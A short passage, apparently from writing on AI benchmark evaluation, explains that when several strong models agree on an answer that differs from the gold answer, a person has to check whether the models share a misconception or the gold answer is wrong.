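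Large votes can help find such faults. If several strong models converge on the same answer and it differs from the gold answer, the models may share a misconception, or the gold answer may be wrong. A person has to check which, but a nearly saturated benchmark has few such questions to check.
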